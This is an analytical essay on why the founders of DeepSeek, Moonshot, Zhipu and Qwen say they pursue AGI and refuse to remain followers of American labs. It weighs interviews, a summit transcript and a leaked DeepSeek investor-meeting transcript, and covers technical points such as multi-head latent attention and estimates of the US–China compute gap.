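# Why the Founders of Chinese AI Labs Say They Pursue the Frontier

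## Who leads China's frontier AI labs, and where have they explained themselves?

China's frontier AI labs are the companies and corporate research teams that build Chinese AI models to compete with the best in the world. Five get most of the attention: DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team. All five train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, and most of them let anyone download their models for free. Their leaders have occasionally explained why they pursue the frontier. Most of what they have said is in seven documents from 2023 to 2026, which differ a good deal in audience and in how far a reader can trust the wording. These documents contain the reasons that founders chose to give to particular listeners, which may differ from their actual motives.

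The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, though each founder defines it a little differently. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The founders usually call this "open source", even when the training data stays private. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. An API is a paid interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, needed to train and run models.

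### The firms and their leaders

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer model. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, built the fund after studying artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University. According to the interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, High-Flyer had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and no other Chinese company outside the technology giants had as many. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu Lili 于丽丽, 2023) reported that the fund named its new large-model organisation DeepSeek in May 2023. Liang funded the lab from his personal wealth for three years and took no outside money, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026). In June 2026 DeepSeek raised its first round, of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reported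 that the deal made it China's most valuable AI startup.

Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Zhipu in 2019 to commercialise the university's research. His laboratory was then doing well internationally in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, but he halted work on both so that everyone could move to large models. Tang is now chief scientist, and Zhang Peng is chief executive. Alibaba, Tencent and several local-government funds backed the company before its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Its flagship models are called GLM, and it focuses on state customers, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The company uses the name Z.ai abroad and Knowledge Atlas on the stock exchange. The financial outlet Wallstreetcn uses the stock-exchange name in its report on a January summit, *China's "Four AI Giants"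 Rarely Share the Stage* (2026).

Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, was Tang's student. Born in 1992, he finished first in his class at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and turned down Apple to start Recurrent AI. He left in early 2023 to found Moonshot, and five of Recurrent's investors went to arbitration in Hong Kong over his departure. Caixin Global reports that Moonshot raised more than $1.3 billion in 2024, with Tencent and Alibaba among the backers. Its chatbot, Kimi, first became known for its ability to read very long documents. After DeepSeek's advances in early 2025, Moonshot cut its advertising and shifted resources to building stronger models. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with a record 2.8 trillion parameters. Investors raised their valuation of the company from about $8 billion to $50 billion within roughly six months of 2026, while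 it prepared to list in Hong Kong.

MiniMax is the most consumer-focused of the startups, building companion and video apps alongside its language models. Yan Junjie, a former vice president of the facial-recognition company SenseTime, founded it in Shanghai in late 2021. Alibaba, Tencent and the game developer miHoYo were among its early backers. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, a day after Zhipu.

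The Qwen team is part of Alibaba, so it has no founder in the same sense. Lin Junyang was its technical lead when he spoke in public in January 2026, and his remarks give a senior employee's view of the team at that time. Qwen has released open models since August 2023. Much of its work serves Alibaba Cloud's customers, and Lin said that just meeting delivery requirements used up the vast majority of its compute. He guessed that total American compute was ten to a hundred times China's.

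The five leaders' accounts are not independent. Tang taught Yang. Alibaba runs Qwen and has also invested in Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, while Tencent has invested in those three and DeepSeek. Two founders who give the same reason may have reached it separately, or picked it up from each other or from a shared investor.

### The main documents

The two earliest interviewers were the trade publications Waves, an imprint of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, and Overseas Unicorn, which covers technology investing. The table lists the seven documents in order.

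| Date | Speaker and occasion | Audience | State of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Liang, interview with Waves | Chinese business readers | Published interview; English versions are unofficial |
| February 2024 | Yang, interview with Overseas Unicorn | Investors and founders | Published interview in Chinese |
| July 2024 | Liang, second interview with Waves | Chinese business readers | Published interview; English versions are unofficial |
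| 8 January 2026 | Tang, letter on Zhipu's listing day | People with a stake in the company | Written text |
| 10 January 2026 | Tang, Yang and Lin, AGI-Next summit in Beijing | Researchers and rival companies | Unofficial transcript; the main English version is half as long |
| 20 May 2026 | Liang, online meeting | Investors in DeepSeek's first round | Unconfirmed machine transcript, leaked in July |
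| 2026 | Yan, podcast in English | Listeners abroad | Yan's own words in English |

The two Waves interviews are the most reliable sources for Liang's views. He gave both on the record, and the second is long and specific. The interviewers admired him, and their introduction to the 2024 piece calls him a "technological idealist", so their questions are unlikely to amount to hard cross-examination, though they did ask how a company that gives away its innovations can defend its position. Later writers have also made some of his statements more absolute. A Chinese article of July 2026, which Sinocism (2026) published in translation, credits Liang with a principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". In the 2024 interview, as ChinaTalk translated it, he said only that DeepSeek had no financing plans "in the short term".

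Yang and Tang both had investors to consider when they explained themselves. Moonshot was raising money in the year of Yang's interview, and Tang's letter, released the day his company went public, was bound to have shareholders among its readers. The AGI-Next summit, which Liang did not attend, is a useful check on both men because the speakers were addressing competitors and fellow researchers. Tang, who convened it, said there that the gap with American models "might still be widening", a remark unlikely to help his company's share price two days after it listed.

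The summit's text also has weaknesses as a source. An influencer account, Cyber Zen Heart, released the Chinese transcript, and the newsletter ChinaTalk cut it by half for its English edition, which includes only a short summary of Yang's talk. In that summary, Yang explains why he continues to develop AGI by quoting from a conversation he had with Kimi, his own company's chatbot. He evidently liked the answer enough to repeat it on stage, but the summary doesn't give his reason in his own words.

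### The transcript of Liang's investor meeting

The record of Liang's meeting with investors on 20 May 2026 is the longest and richest of the seven documents, but its wording is the least reliable. Several versions began to circulate in the second half of July. The Chinese text opens with a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, and Fan and Li (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that their employer, Bloomberg, had not verified it either. Fortune (2026) misidentified the audience, describing a session "with staff", although Liang begins by welcoming the investors.

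Speech-recognition software produced the text. Sentences break off, one rival's name appears only as asterisks, and some words make no sense. An investor asks about building a coding agent that would catch up with "MILES" and reach the level of "Office". The Low Down (2026), a newsletter on Asian technology that translated parts of the session, kept both words and explained "MILES" in a note as DeepSeek's own training framework. But a company wouldn't try to catch up with its own training framework, so the investor much more likely said Mythos and Opus, two models from the American company Anthropic. Another questioner compares DeepSeek's next model with "O4.7", which looks like a version of Opus. If Yang and colleagues are right that Mythos prompted the fundraising, DeepSeek was certainly thinking about Mythos that spring.

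A similar slip probably affects a much more important term. In his opening remarks, Liang says that robots, or "embodied intelligence", should come late in DeepSeek's plans because building them by hand now would be exhausting. He repeats the argument almost word for word in the question session, but there the text reads "general intelligence". Taken literally, the second version would mean he was telling investors that DeepSeek is putting off what it exists to build. He almost certainly meant robots both times, but The Low Down translated the sentence as it stood.

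36Kr's English translation contains errors that are not in the Chinese text. It multiplies the funding figures by ten, turning a round of about 50 billion yuan into 500 billion, probably because Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million (亿). Liang mentions 500亿, which is 50 billion, and Sinocism, which prints the Chinese and English side by side, translates it correctly. 36Kr also has Liang speak of a decision "not to open source". In the Chinese, he says DeepSeek will keep releasing its models, probably including the strongest one, and only this reading fits the rest of the session.

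Commentary can also depart from what a founder said. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an essay on the leaked minutes, describes Liang as inspired by Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T. In the transcript, an investor brings up Bell Labs, and Liang replies that DeepSeek has no model to imitate.

Still, the meeting took place, and the gist is very likely Liang's. Two accounts appeared on 18 June, a month before the leak. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang had repeatedly stressed the goal of AGI to investors in May. *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) described a "four-hour meeting" that was already something of a legend among investors. Bloomberg had separately reported Liang's promise to investors to keep developing open-source models. The text also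 fits its date, since Liang mentions a model release at the end of April and expects the next at the end of June.

So we can reasonably attribute to Liang the positions he returns to over four hours, such as his commitment to AGI and to open models. Single phrases and numbers need more caution. For example, ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". The Chinese text does contain those words, but a speech-recognition transcript is not enough evidence for such a serious accusation.

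### The leak and the suspended funding round

Before the questions began, the host warned the investors that Liang had shared sensitive information and asked them not to record the screen or pass on figures, especially chip counts. Nobody has publicly identified the person who ignored the host.

When the remarks leaked, DeepSeek was already negotiating a second funding round, seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation (the company's value before the new money comes in) of at least 480 billion yuan. In late July, days after the remarks went viral, DeepSeek told some prospective investors that it would not sign agreements as planned. Bloomberg's Fan and Li heard from people familiar with the matter that the suspension stemmed "in part" from Liang's frustration at the online reports. ChinaTalk goes further, saying that a furious Liang paused the round and pushed back plans for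 a stock-market listing. Bloomberg's wording is safer, since its sources left room for other causes.

The pause was short. In *报道称DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*, published on 5 August, Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) relayed a report by the Chinese magazine Caijing that DeepSeek had restarted the round. According to the report, DeepSeek now wanted to raise 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion and planned to sign in late August.

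## Why do they say they want AGI at all?

The founders say they want AGI out of curiosity, to benefit humanity, or because they see the work as their vocation. Those who cite curiosity want to know how intelligence works and whether a machine can have it. Those who cite benefits expect AGI, for example, to cure diseases or help people whom earlier technology didn't reach. Those who describe a vocation want to spend their lives on the work, whatever comes of it. Liang Wenfeng mostly cites curiosity, though by 2026 he was talking more about usefulness. Yang Zhilin's fullest argument is about benefit to humanity, but much of what he says elsewhere sounds like vocation. Tang Jie cites both curiosity and vocation, and Lin Junyang talks about benefiting particular people.

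These reasons commit the founders to different things. A founder motivated only by curiosity should be content if a rival finds the answer and publishes it. One who wants to help people has to explain which people, and how AGI would reach them. One who sees the work as a vocation is committed to little more than continuing it.

### Liang's conjecture about language

When Yu Lili 于丽丽 asked Liang in May 2023 why a hedge fund would build large models, he replied that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could do next, and that for them the question was how, not why. Difficulty alone is an odd reason, since many hard things aren't worth doing. But he seems to have picked AGI as a problem that matched the people he had. He seems to have seen finance in the same way, calling it complex enough after his team had tried many fields and succeeded there.

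Liang gave a better reason when Yu asked why DeepSeek would stick to research. He said it was driven by curiosity. He thought human intelligence might, in essence, be language, and that when people believe they are thinking, they might really be weaving language in their heads. If that is right, a program that learns to continue any text well enough may have to learn to think, and AGI could come out of a large language model. Liang also wanted to study the mysteries of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

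Testing the conjecture meant building the program, which cost far more than copying one. Liang said DeepSeek could reproduce an existing model in a few training runs, or adjust someone else's, because the papers and code were public. Research required all kinds of experiments and comparisons, so it needed more chips and better people. When Yu asked what excited him most, Liang said it was finding out whether the conjecture was true.

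"If we have to find a commercial reason" for this, he said, "we probably can't," because basic research earns so little relative to its cost. He compared the chips to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and has people at home who are eager to play.

The chips are the best evidence that Liang meant what he said about curiosity. High-Flyer had 10,000 of them by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Liang said that a firm interested only in trading would have needed just a few. But some of the research he described was aimed at finding a concise way to describe the whole financial market, which a trading firm would want even without much curiosity. He also had a practical reason to talk about curiosity in public, because DeepSeek was hiring and passion was one of the two things he looked for in applicants. He lost little by disclaiming profit, since he had already talked to venture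 capitalists and found that many of them wanted products and an exit as soon as possible.

Curiosity is now DeepSeek's official reason, since the company gives its mission as "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". Liang has also given other reasons. In his second interview with Yu, in July 2024, he said he always asks whether something can make society run more efficiently. In May 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek was pursuing something useful to humanity and beyond money. In the unconfirmed transcript that The Low Down translated, he says that many great companies have pursued something beyond profit, and that this made their business better.

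That is far from having no commercial reason. Liang may have changed his mind, but the change of audience is probably enough to explain the difference. A founder's indifference to returns can appeal to readers of business news, but not to someone who has just invested in him. Liang told the same investors that DeepSeek had to survive as a company, and that if technical progress stopped, it could support itself by selling access to its models. He had also put up 40% of DeepSeek's first funding round himself. ChinaTalk's essay on the leaked minutes says it is hard to doubt the conviction of a man who has staked so much of his wealth. That seems fair, though the money also bought him a larger share of a very valuable company.

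### Liang's roadmap to AGI

At the 2026 meeting Liang also set out an order of work, which ChinaTalk reports he called the "main quest". It begins with two things that already exist: chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and agents, which are models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own. Liang wants DeepSeek to work on coding agents before agents for finance or medicine, because a coding agent can do so much else.

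Continual learning comes next. Current models mostly stop learning once their developers finish training them. A model can work out something new during a task, but the next task starts from the same trained model. Liang thinks this is what holds agents back. He told investors that nobody in the world had found a method that really works, and that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but no success with any of them. He said learning may need many technologies, so he couldn't point to one technique and promise it by a date. He compared the research to a lucky dip. It is at least cheap, because it uses few chips and no full-time team, only a lot of people thinking about the problem.

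If continual learning works, models can do much more to build their successors. Liang said DeepSeek already wants each model to make the company's researchers more efficient, so that they finish the next version sooner. DeepSeek therefore aims first to build a model that is useful to itself, and puts other people's needs second. He admitted this was an odd way to think, but he believes it's the fastest route to AGI.

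The reasoning is that progress compounds, because each model can speed up work on the next. As a made-up example, suppose the first model takes twelve months to build and each model cuts the time for the next by a fifth. Five models then take about 40 months instead of 60, and most of the saving comes late. A model that simply pleases more customers speeds up the next one only through the revenue it brings in. Compounding is also why Liang expects AGI to arrive without a critical point but not at a steady pace.

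But the saving applies only to work that AI can do. A training run still takes as long as the chips need, and labelling good data still takes people's time, at least for now. Liang said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data by hand at the time, and that more money or chips could speed up the work only so far. He also said AI helped DeepSeek only when it worked alongside people. So the loop he described had barely started.

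Robots come last in Liang's plan. He told the investors he included them because most of what ordinary people want is food, clothing, shelter, travel and leisure, and they don't need a computer for those. Machines that meet these needs must act in the physical world. He would rather wait than build the robots by hand, because models that can learn continually should make the work easy. Each robot should then help build the next, as each model does.

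Under the roadmap, DeepSeek takes on a project only if it makes the next model more intelligent or helps researchers build it faster. Video generation does neither. It may be a good product, but it would take chips and people away from the main goal. According to ChinaTalk, Liang also considers world models, which learn to predict how a physical scene will unfold, irrelevant to higher levels of intelligence, even though he expects robots eventually.

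Liang's old conjecture that thinking is a language process probably still influences him. If it is right, a lab can leave pictures until later. In 2023 he expected to start with language and then build models with vision, so the plan has become narrower. Other founders disagree. Lin said at the January 2026 summit that anything intelligent should naturally handle images and sound as well as text, though he acknowledged that scholars differ, and Tang made combining the senses a priority for the year. Liang's evidence is that he sees no ceiling yet to scaling language models. That is a decent reason for a lab short of chips to stay with language for now, though it doesn't show that vision adds nothing to intelligence.

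Curiosity explains the roadmap better than a wish to benefit humanity does. DeepSeek's researchers benefit first at almost every step, and ordinary people's needs appear only with the robots. Liang connects the two by saying that a model that is good for DeepSeek is "probably good for others too". That is likely true for programmers, but it is less obvious for someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine. Liang told investors that hallucination, where a model confidently states something false, hurts users but isn't a priority.

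ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek tries to limit compulsory tasks to half of its employees' working time and lets them spend the rest on whatever interests them, on the theory that people under constant pressure don't have good research ideas. Even a purely ambitious lab might have reason to adopt this policy, so we can't tell from it whether DeepSeek is motivated by curiosity or ambition.

### Yang's mountain without a summit

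In a February 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, Yang said that AGI and products were both goals in themselves. He hoped to combine OpenAI's technology idealism with the business philosophy of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. He also expected progress to depend eventually on data from users, so a company that neglected them might never reach AGI. Liang's plan, by contrast, puts the lab's own needs first and trusts that users will benefit later.

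By the following year he was talking about it more philosophically. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, a summary of an interview he gave in 2025, describes him reading *The Beginning of Infinity*, a 2011 book by the British physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch argues that knowledge can grow without limit, because people can always look for better explanations and every good explanation raises new questions. Yang repeated two of Deutsch's maxims, that problems are inevitable and that they are soluble. He also repeated Deutsch's contrast between science and the static societies before it, which explained thunder as anger and did not expect a better explanation.

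Yang had earlier compared running Moonshot to climbing an unknown snowy mountain, and he later said of the mountain, "I hope it has no end." He thinks AGI may be a direction rather than a step that somebody reaches overnight. Models already beat 99% of people in some mathematics and programming contests, he said, but none of those wins was the arrival of AGI. He also expects society to take far longer to reorganise around AI than engineers take to build it, as happened with the steam engine.

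Yang's hope that the mountain has no end suggests that his motive is vocation, with a good deal of curiosity. If Deutsch is right that each solution opens up better problems, it is reasonable to want never to finish. The view is also convenient for Moonshot, because a company with no endpoint can't be accused of failing to reach it and always has a reason to train another model. At the January 2026 summit, Yang said he hoped to go on from K4 and K5 to K100 over the next ten to twenty years.

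### The argument from the upper bound of civilisation

At the same summit Yang offered an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's enjoyment of climbing. It comes from his conversation with Kimi, which Wallstreetcn printed more fully than ChinaTalk did. The question was whether development should go on, since AGI might let people explore the universe in partnership with machines but might also threaten humanity. The answer, which he called enlightening, was yes. The translation doesn't mark where Kimi's answer stops and Yang's comments start, but he plainly endorses the whole of it. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

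1. Humanity has problems that it can't solve with its present abilities, among them many cancers, the supply of energy and badly designed social arrangements.
2. AGI would extend human cognition far enough to solve them.
3. Nothing else would.
4. People can probably manage the risks of AGI as they develop it.
5. So to give up AGI is to give up the upper bound of human civilisation, and fear of the risks can't justify that.

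Few people would dispute that these problems exist, and the claim that AGI would solve them has become easier to believe with each generation of models. For example, Yang said that he couldn't answer 99% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many fields, while Moonshot's model scored 45%. The claim is strongest for cancer and energy, where the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge. It is often weaker for social problems, because two groups that want the same land or tax revenue may already understand each other well, and a more intelligent machine won't necessarily get either of them to give way.

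Yang never states the third premise, that only AGI can raise the limit on what civilisation can achieve, but his conclusion depends on it. If doctors and physicists could get the same results with narrower AI tools, giving up AGI would delay progress, and perhaps many people would die as a result, but it wouldn't lower that limit. Oddly, Deutsch disagrees with Yang here. He holds that humans are already "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. On that view, human civilisation has no upper limit for AGI to raise.

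Yang could make the weaker claim that AGI would speed up progress. In the 2025 interview he called AI a magnifier for human civilisation and said it can shorten the twenty or thirty years a person needs to learn a subject from scratch. Deutsch could agree that this matters enormously if discoveries increasingly demand more learning than fits into a working life. But an argument about speed allows for delay. A country that pauses AGI for ten years loses ten years of progress, which it can weigh against whatever it gains in safety. Yang's original argument makes the choice look like one between continuing and giving up AGI for ever, though few people who worry about AGI are asking to give it up for ever.

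He is confident about the risk because he thinks every technical breakthrough has carried some. That may well be true, but if a particular breakthrough could end civilisation, then civilisation's upper bound is at stake whether or not we pursue it.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that somebody should build AGI. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek would carry on if Moonshot closed. Yang needs a further reason why Moonshot in particular should build it, and he had given one just before he mentioned his conversation with Kimi. He said that electricity from Shenzhen is the same as electricity from Beijing, but the intelligence of a designer differs from that of a chief executive, and that to make a model is to create a worldview. If so, one more lab adds something that the others can't supply.

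It is a modest reason next to the fate of civilisation, but it is the one that bears on his own company.

It is also somewhat unclear whose civilisation AGI would advance. In the 2025 interview, Yang said people find meaning in creation, experience and love, and he expected AI to eventually take over most creative work. People would still enjoy the cures and the cheap energy, but machines would do much of the exploring that he and Deutsch admire.

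### Zhipu's search for what AGI is

In his summit talk, "Let Machines Think Like Humans", Tang recalled that Zhipu started from the question of whether machines could think even a little like people. His colleague Zixuan Li goes further in ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*, saying that the company was chasing AGI from the start, though not yet with language models. Its main product then was AMiner, a service similar to Google Scholar that maps researchers and their papers. An academic search engine isn't an obvious first step towards AGI, so this account is probably partly hindsight. But Tang also remembers that when Alibaba asked him in 2019 for one slide about the future, he titled it "AGI-Next30" and filled it with what to do over the next thirty years. Zhipu moved to language models in 2020 and published its first GLM paper in 2021, well before ChatGPT made such work popular.

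Tang admits that nobody can define AGI precisely. Zhang Peng, his chief executive at Zhipu, is equally cautious about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. Reuters (2025) reported that Zhang told reporters in September 2025 that the idea was too vague to tie to a date, and that even if superintelligence arrived by 2030, it would probably exceed humans only in some respects. In a podcast that the website High Capacity quotes, Zhang said that making money was not the only reason for founding Zhipu, and that the original goal was to explore what AGI ultimately is.

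Tang uses people as the standard in place of a definition of AGI. He looks for something humans do far better than models and tries to build it. At the summit he named self-reflection, memory that keeps growing, and the ability to combine sight, sound and touch. He had drawn up a similar plan in 2020, based on psychologists' distinction between fast, habitual thought and slow, deliberate thought, with an added module for self-learning. He thinks machines may one day be conscious, but he acknowledged that experts at the labs disagree about whether models can even be self-aware.

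The method helps Zhipu's researchers decide what to work on next, which a definition might not. It is less useful for deciding when to stop, or whether a machine should copy people at all. Liang reminded his investors that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had played a move that no human had ever seen. Tang doesn't really disagree. He starts from human thought but wants to go beyond it, because he expects that a computer's storage, programming and search together could exceed human abilities in certain areas.

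Tang defended asking questions about machine selfhood, which some people find too remote to bother with, by saying that continuous exploration of the unknown is what ultimately drives civilisation. Yang, who spoke after him that day, sounded very similar. But Yang promises cures and energy, while Tang mostly leaves the rewards of exploration unspecified, so his reason is curiosity.

Tang's sense of vocation shows in the stories he tells. Over coffee in Hong Kong, he once mentioned to the computer scientist Yang Qiang that he had been drinking too much coffee. Yang replied that if they could be as addicted to research as Tang was to coffee, their research would be excellent. Tang says the remark has influenced him since 2008, and that AGI suits people with that kind of dedication because it rewards years of effort and offers no quick wins. He also told the audience that if his knowledge never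 makes it into something like Wikipedia, he will have contributed nothing to the world in a hundred years' time. He was explaining how models might store memories, but the example suggests that he wants his work to outlast him.

All this could describe any university professor, but Zhang says a company suits the search for AGI better than pure research does. Two accounts from the summit support him. Lin recalled that in 2023 many master's and doctoral students didn't have the computers to run experiments on a model with 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. The second account is about Zhipu, which released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 with good test scores. Users asked the model to write a playable version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single prompt, and the result was full of bugs. A university group could have published the scores and never learned of this problem. Zhipu responded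 by collecting a large number of real programming environments and training the model in them.

For companies, these advantages come with having to serve customers, who may want something other than an answer to what AGI is. Tang said in the same talk that the field could no longer rely on scaling alone, which he called a lazy approach, and needed to look for new paradigms. That kind of search is closer to the purpose of a university than of a company.

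### Lin and the languages that models left out

Lin gave the most concrete account of benefit, largely as a series of accidents. In 2023 the Qwen team thought Chinese and English would be enough. Then he asked some Korean friends, who were building a model called Solar, why they hadn't based it on Qwen. They told him Qwen didn't understand any Korean, according to ChinaTalk's translation. He was hurt, looked into it and found the problem simple to fix. Friends in Pakistan kept urging him to add Urdu because they had no large model they could use. Qwen3, the team's 2025 series, supports 119 languages and dialects.

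Qwen's small models have a similar history. The team had built one with 1.8 billion parameters for internal tests, and Lin saw no point in releasing a model that was almost unusable. A junior colleague persuaded him to release it by pointing out that students could run it on the machines they had, which might help them graduate on time.

Lin said that if a developer's goal isn't to help all of humanity, it might be better not to build the technology. He is more credible than most who say this, because he went on to say where Qwen falls short. Its models didn't cover African languages, for which data is hard to collect, and many people in Africa still use phones too basic to run such software. Alibaba also has a commercial motive, since it sells cloud services abroad and a model that understands Korean or Urdu has more potential customers.

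But these are reasons to make models cheap, small and multilingual, and none of them requires AGI. An Urdu speaker in 2023 needed a model that understood Urdu, and a student needed one that would run on an old computer. Lin's reason for wanting AGI is different from his reason for helping people, and it is curiosity. He said the team's inner pursuit went beyond serving developers and researchers, and was to find out whether they could build a single agent that sees, hears, speaks and acts. He traced the idea back to 2022, when he and his colleagues sketched a system with a brain in the middle and didn't know what the brain would be.

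## Why do they refuse to remain followers?

American companies were going to build stronger models anyway, so a Chinese company could have waited a few months and copied whatever worked. Most of the Chinese industry was doing roughly that in 2024. Curiosity doesn't explain why a Chinese lab should go first instead. Liang Wenfeng made the fullest case against following in July 2024, in his second interview with Waves, two months after DeepSeek released its V2 model.

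### Liang's case against following

Liang said that during thirty-odd years of the IT boom, Chinese companies took almost no part in real technological innovation and made money from applications of what others had invented. Generations of people in Western-led technical communities had worked to make two trends come true: Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and the scaling law, the finding that models improve predictably with more data and compute. But Chinese companies came to treat Moore's law as something that happened by itself while they waited, and he thought they were now treating the scaling law the same way.

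Liang thought the real gap between China and the United States was the difference between originality and imitation, not the one or two years that people in the industry often cited. "If this doesn't change," he said in ChinaTalk's translation, "China will always be only a follower."

Liang didn't explain why imitation would keep a country behind, but the likely reason is that a company can't start copying a model until it exists. If it needs a year to reproduce each new model, it will still be a year behind in ten years. Copying faster would shorten the delay but not remove it. The models available to copy may also be old. In 2024, many Chinese companies built on Llama, Meta's open model, and Liang estimated that its design was two generations behind the best in the world in training efficiency and running costs.

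Liang argued that somebody in China had to work at the frontier. He pointed to Nvidia, whose lead he credited to a Western community of companies and researchers who can see the next generation of technology coming. Chinese chipmakers struggle, he said, because they have no such community and get their information second-hand. A Chinese lab at the frontier would have first-hand knowledge that other Chinese companies could learn from.

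Liang's second argument was about fairness. He said that as its economy develops, China should become a contributor and stop freeriding. This would be a reason to innovate even if following worked perfectly.

When DeepSeek publishes a new method, China immediately becomes a contributor, but American labs can use the method too. The method narrows the gap only if DeepSeek gets more out of it than they do. Liang answered that the real value lies in the team, which builds up know-how by doing the work. Rivals can't get that experience by reading the paper. This is plausible but hard to check from outside.

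### Multi-head latent attention

Liang's best example of original work was multi-head latent attention (MLA), a new design in V2. A language model uses attention to weigh how much each part of the earlier text matters for the next word. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every earlier token (a word or part of a word). The standard design runs many attention "heads" in parallel, each with its own keys and values. For a long text, these keys and values can fill much of a chip's memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once.

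MLA stores one short list for each token instead of all those keys and values. The heads share the list, and each reconstructs its own keys and values from it. During training, the model learns to compress the information without losing much that matters. According to the introduction to the interview, MLA uses only 5–13% of the memory that the standard design does, so the memory that held one long conversation could hold eight to twenty. The real gain is smaller, because a chip also has to hold the model itself and do the calculations. Still, MLA and a sparse design, in which only part of the model processes each token, together helped DeepSeek cut the cost of running V2 to about one-seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's.

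MLA, a new attention method, came from a young DeepSeek researcher who had been summarising how attention designs had evolved and thought he would try an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team around him, which spent months getting it to work. One AI researcher told Waves that most companies would have dropped the idea at the start for lack of confidence, and that hardly anybody had successfully modified attention since its invention. The second claim is a little generous to DeepSeek, because Google researchers had already published simpler ways to store fewer keys and values, and Llama used one of them.

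Liang called V2 "quite ordinary" by American standards. He thought it surprised people in Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had joined them as a contributor. At least one of them, former OpenAI employee Andrew Carr, applied the training setup in the V2 paper to his own models.

### From confidence to compute

In 2024 Liang thought Chinese companies lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people to invent things. He didn't think a lack of money was holding innovation back, since ByteDance and Tencent were making large profits. When ChatGPT came out, he said, everyone in China from investors to the technology giants decided that the gap was too wide and turned to applications.

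V2 is fairly good evidence for this. Liang said nobody on the team had come back from overseas, and that DeepSeek's staff were mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university. Other Chinese companies could have hired people like that, but few had 10,000 advanced chips, as DeepSeek did, so confidence can't fully explain V2. Liang said in the same interview that DeepSeek's problem was bans on chip shipments and had never been money.

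By May 2026, DeepSeek's founder was attributing nearly all of China's AI gap with the US to a shortage of compute. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he told investors, as quoted in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He blamed the shortage for the talent gap too, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and so learn less.

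Taken literally, this contradicts his 2024 claim that the real gap is between originality and imitation, because it attributes every difference to compute. His audience may explain some of the change, since their money would buy chips. But Chinese labs had probably also become more confident. Moonshot, for example, was confident enough to change the attention mechanism. Yang Zhilin told the AGI-Next summit in January 2026 that the company's next design, Kimi Linear, beat ordinary attention on long tasks and ran six to ten times as fast.

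Yang also said that Moonshot had doubled its token efficiency, meaning roughly that it could get the same result from half the data. It did so with Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) introduced by an American researcher, Keller Jordan. Moonshot added its own technique to keep training stable for a trillion-parameter model. Like much successful research, this work seems to involve a good deal of both originality and imitation.

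### What the estimates of the gap measure

Liang and others have given several figures for the gap between China and the United States. These figures are easy to confuse because they measure different things.

| Date | Speaker | What he compared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Liang | Compute that the best Chinese and the best foreign methods need for the same result | China needs 4 times as much |
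| January 2026 | Lin | Total compute | The US has 10 to 100 times as much |
| May 2026 | Liang | Time behind the US | 6 months to 2 years |
| May 2026 | Liang | Compute used by DeepSeek and by its American rivals | DeepSeek uses about one-twentieth |
| May 2026 | Liang | Active parameters in the largest models | About 800 billion in the US, tens of billions in China |
| May 2026 | Liang | Huawei's newest chips and Nvidia's | Four Huawei chips match one from Nvidia, two years later |

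Liang's 2024 figure of four times the compute is the product of two estimates, which he presented as rough. He thought weaker model designs and training methods might force a Chinese lab to use twice the compute for the same result. He also thought Chinese labs learned about half as much from their data, so they needed twice as much data and twice the compute to process it. He said DeepSeek's aim was to keep closing both gaps.

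This figure compares methods in use at the same time, while the 2026 figure compares DeepSeek with American labs that reached the same point earlier. Getting there later takes much less compute because everyone's methods improve in the meantime. The change from four times as much compute to one-twentieth therefore doesn't mean that DeepSeek improved eightyfold in two years.

Suppose progress across the field cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 4.5 each year. A lab that is two years behind then needs about one-twentieth of the original compute (4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 20), even if its methods are no better than anyone else's. If a lab achieves the same twentyfold reduction when it is only one year behind, progress across the field explains a factor of 4.5, and the lab's own efficiency must account for the rest. So we can't tell how efficient DeepSeek is without knowing how far behind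 it is.

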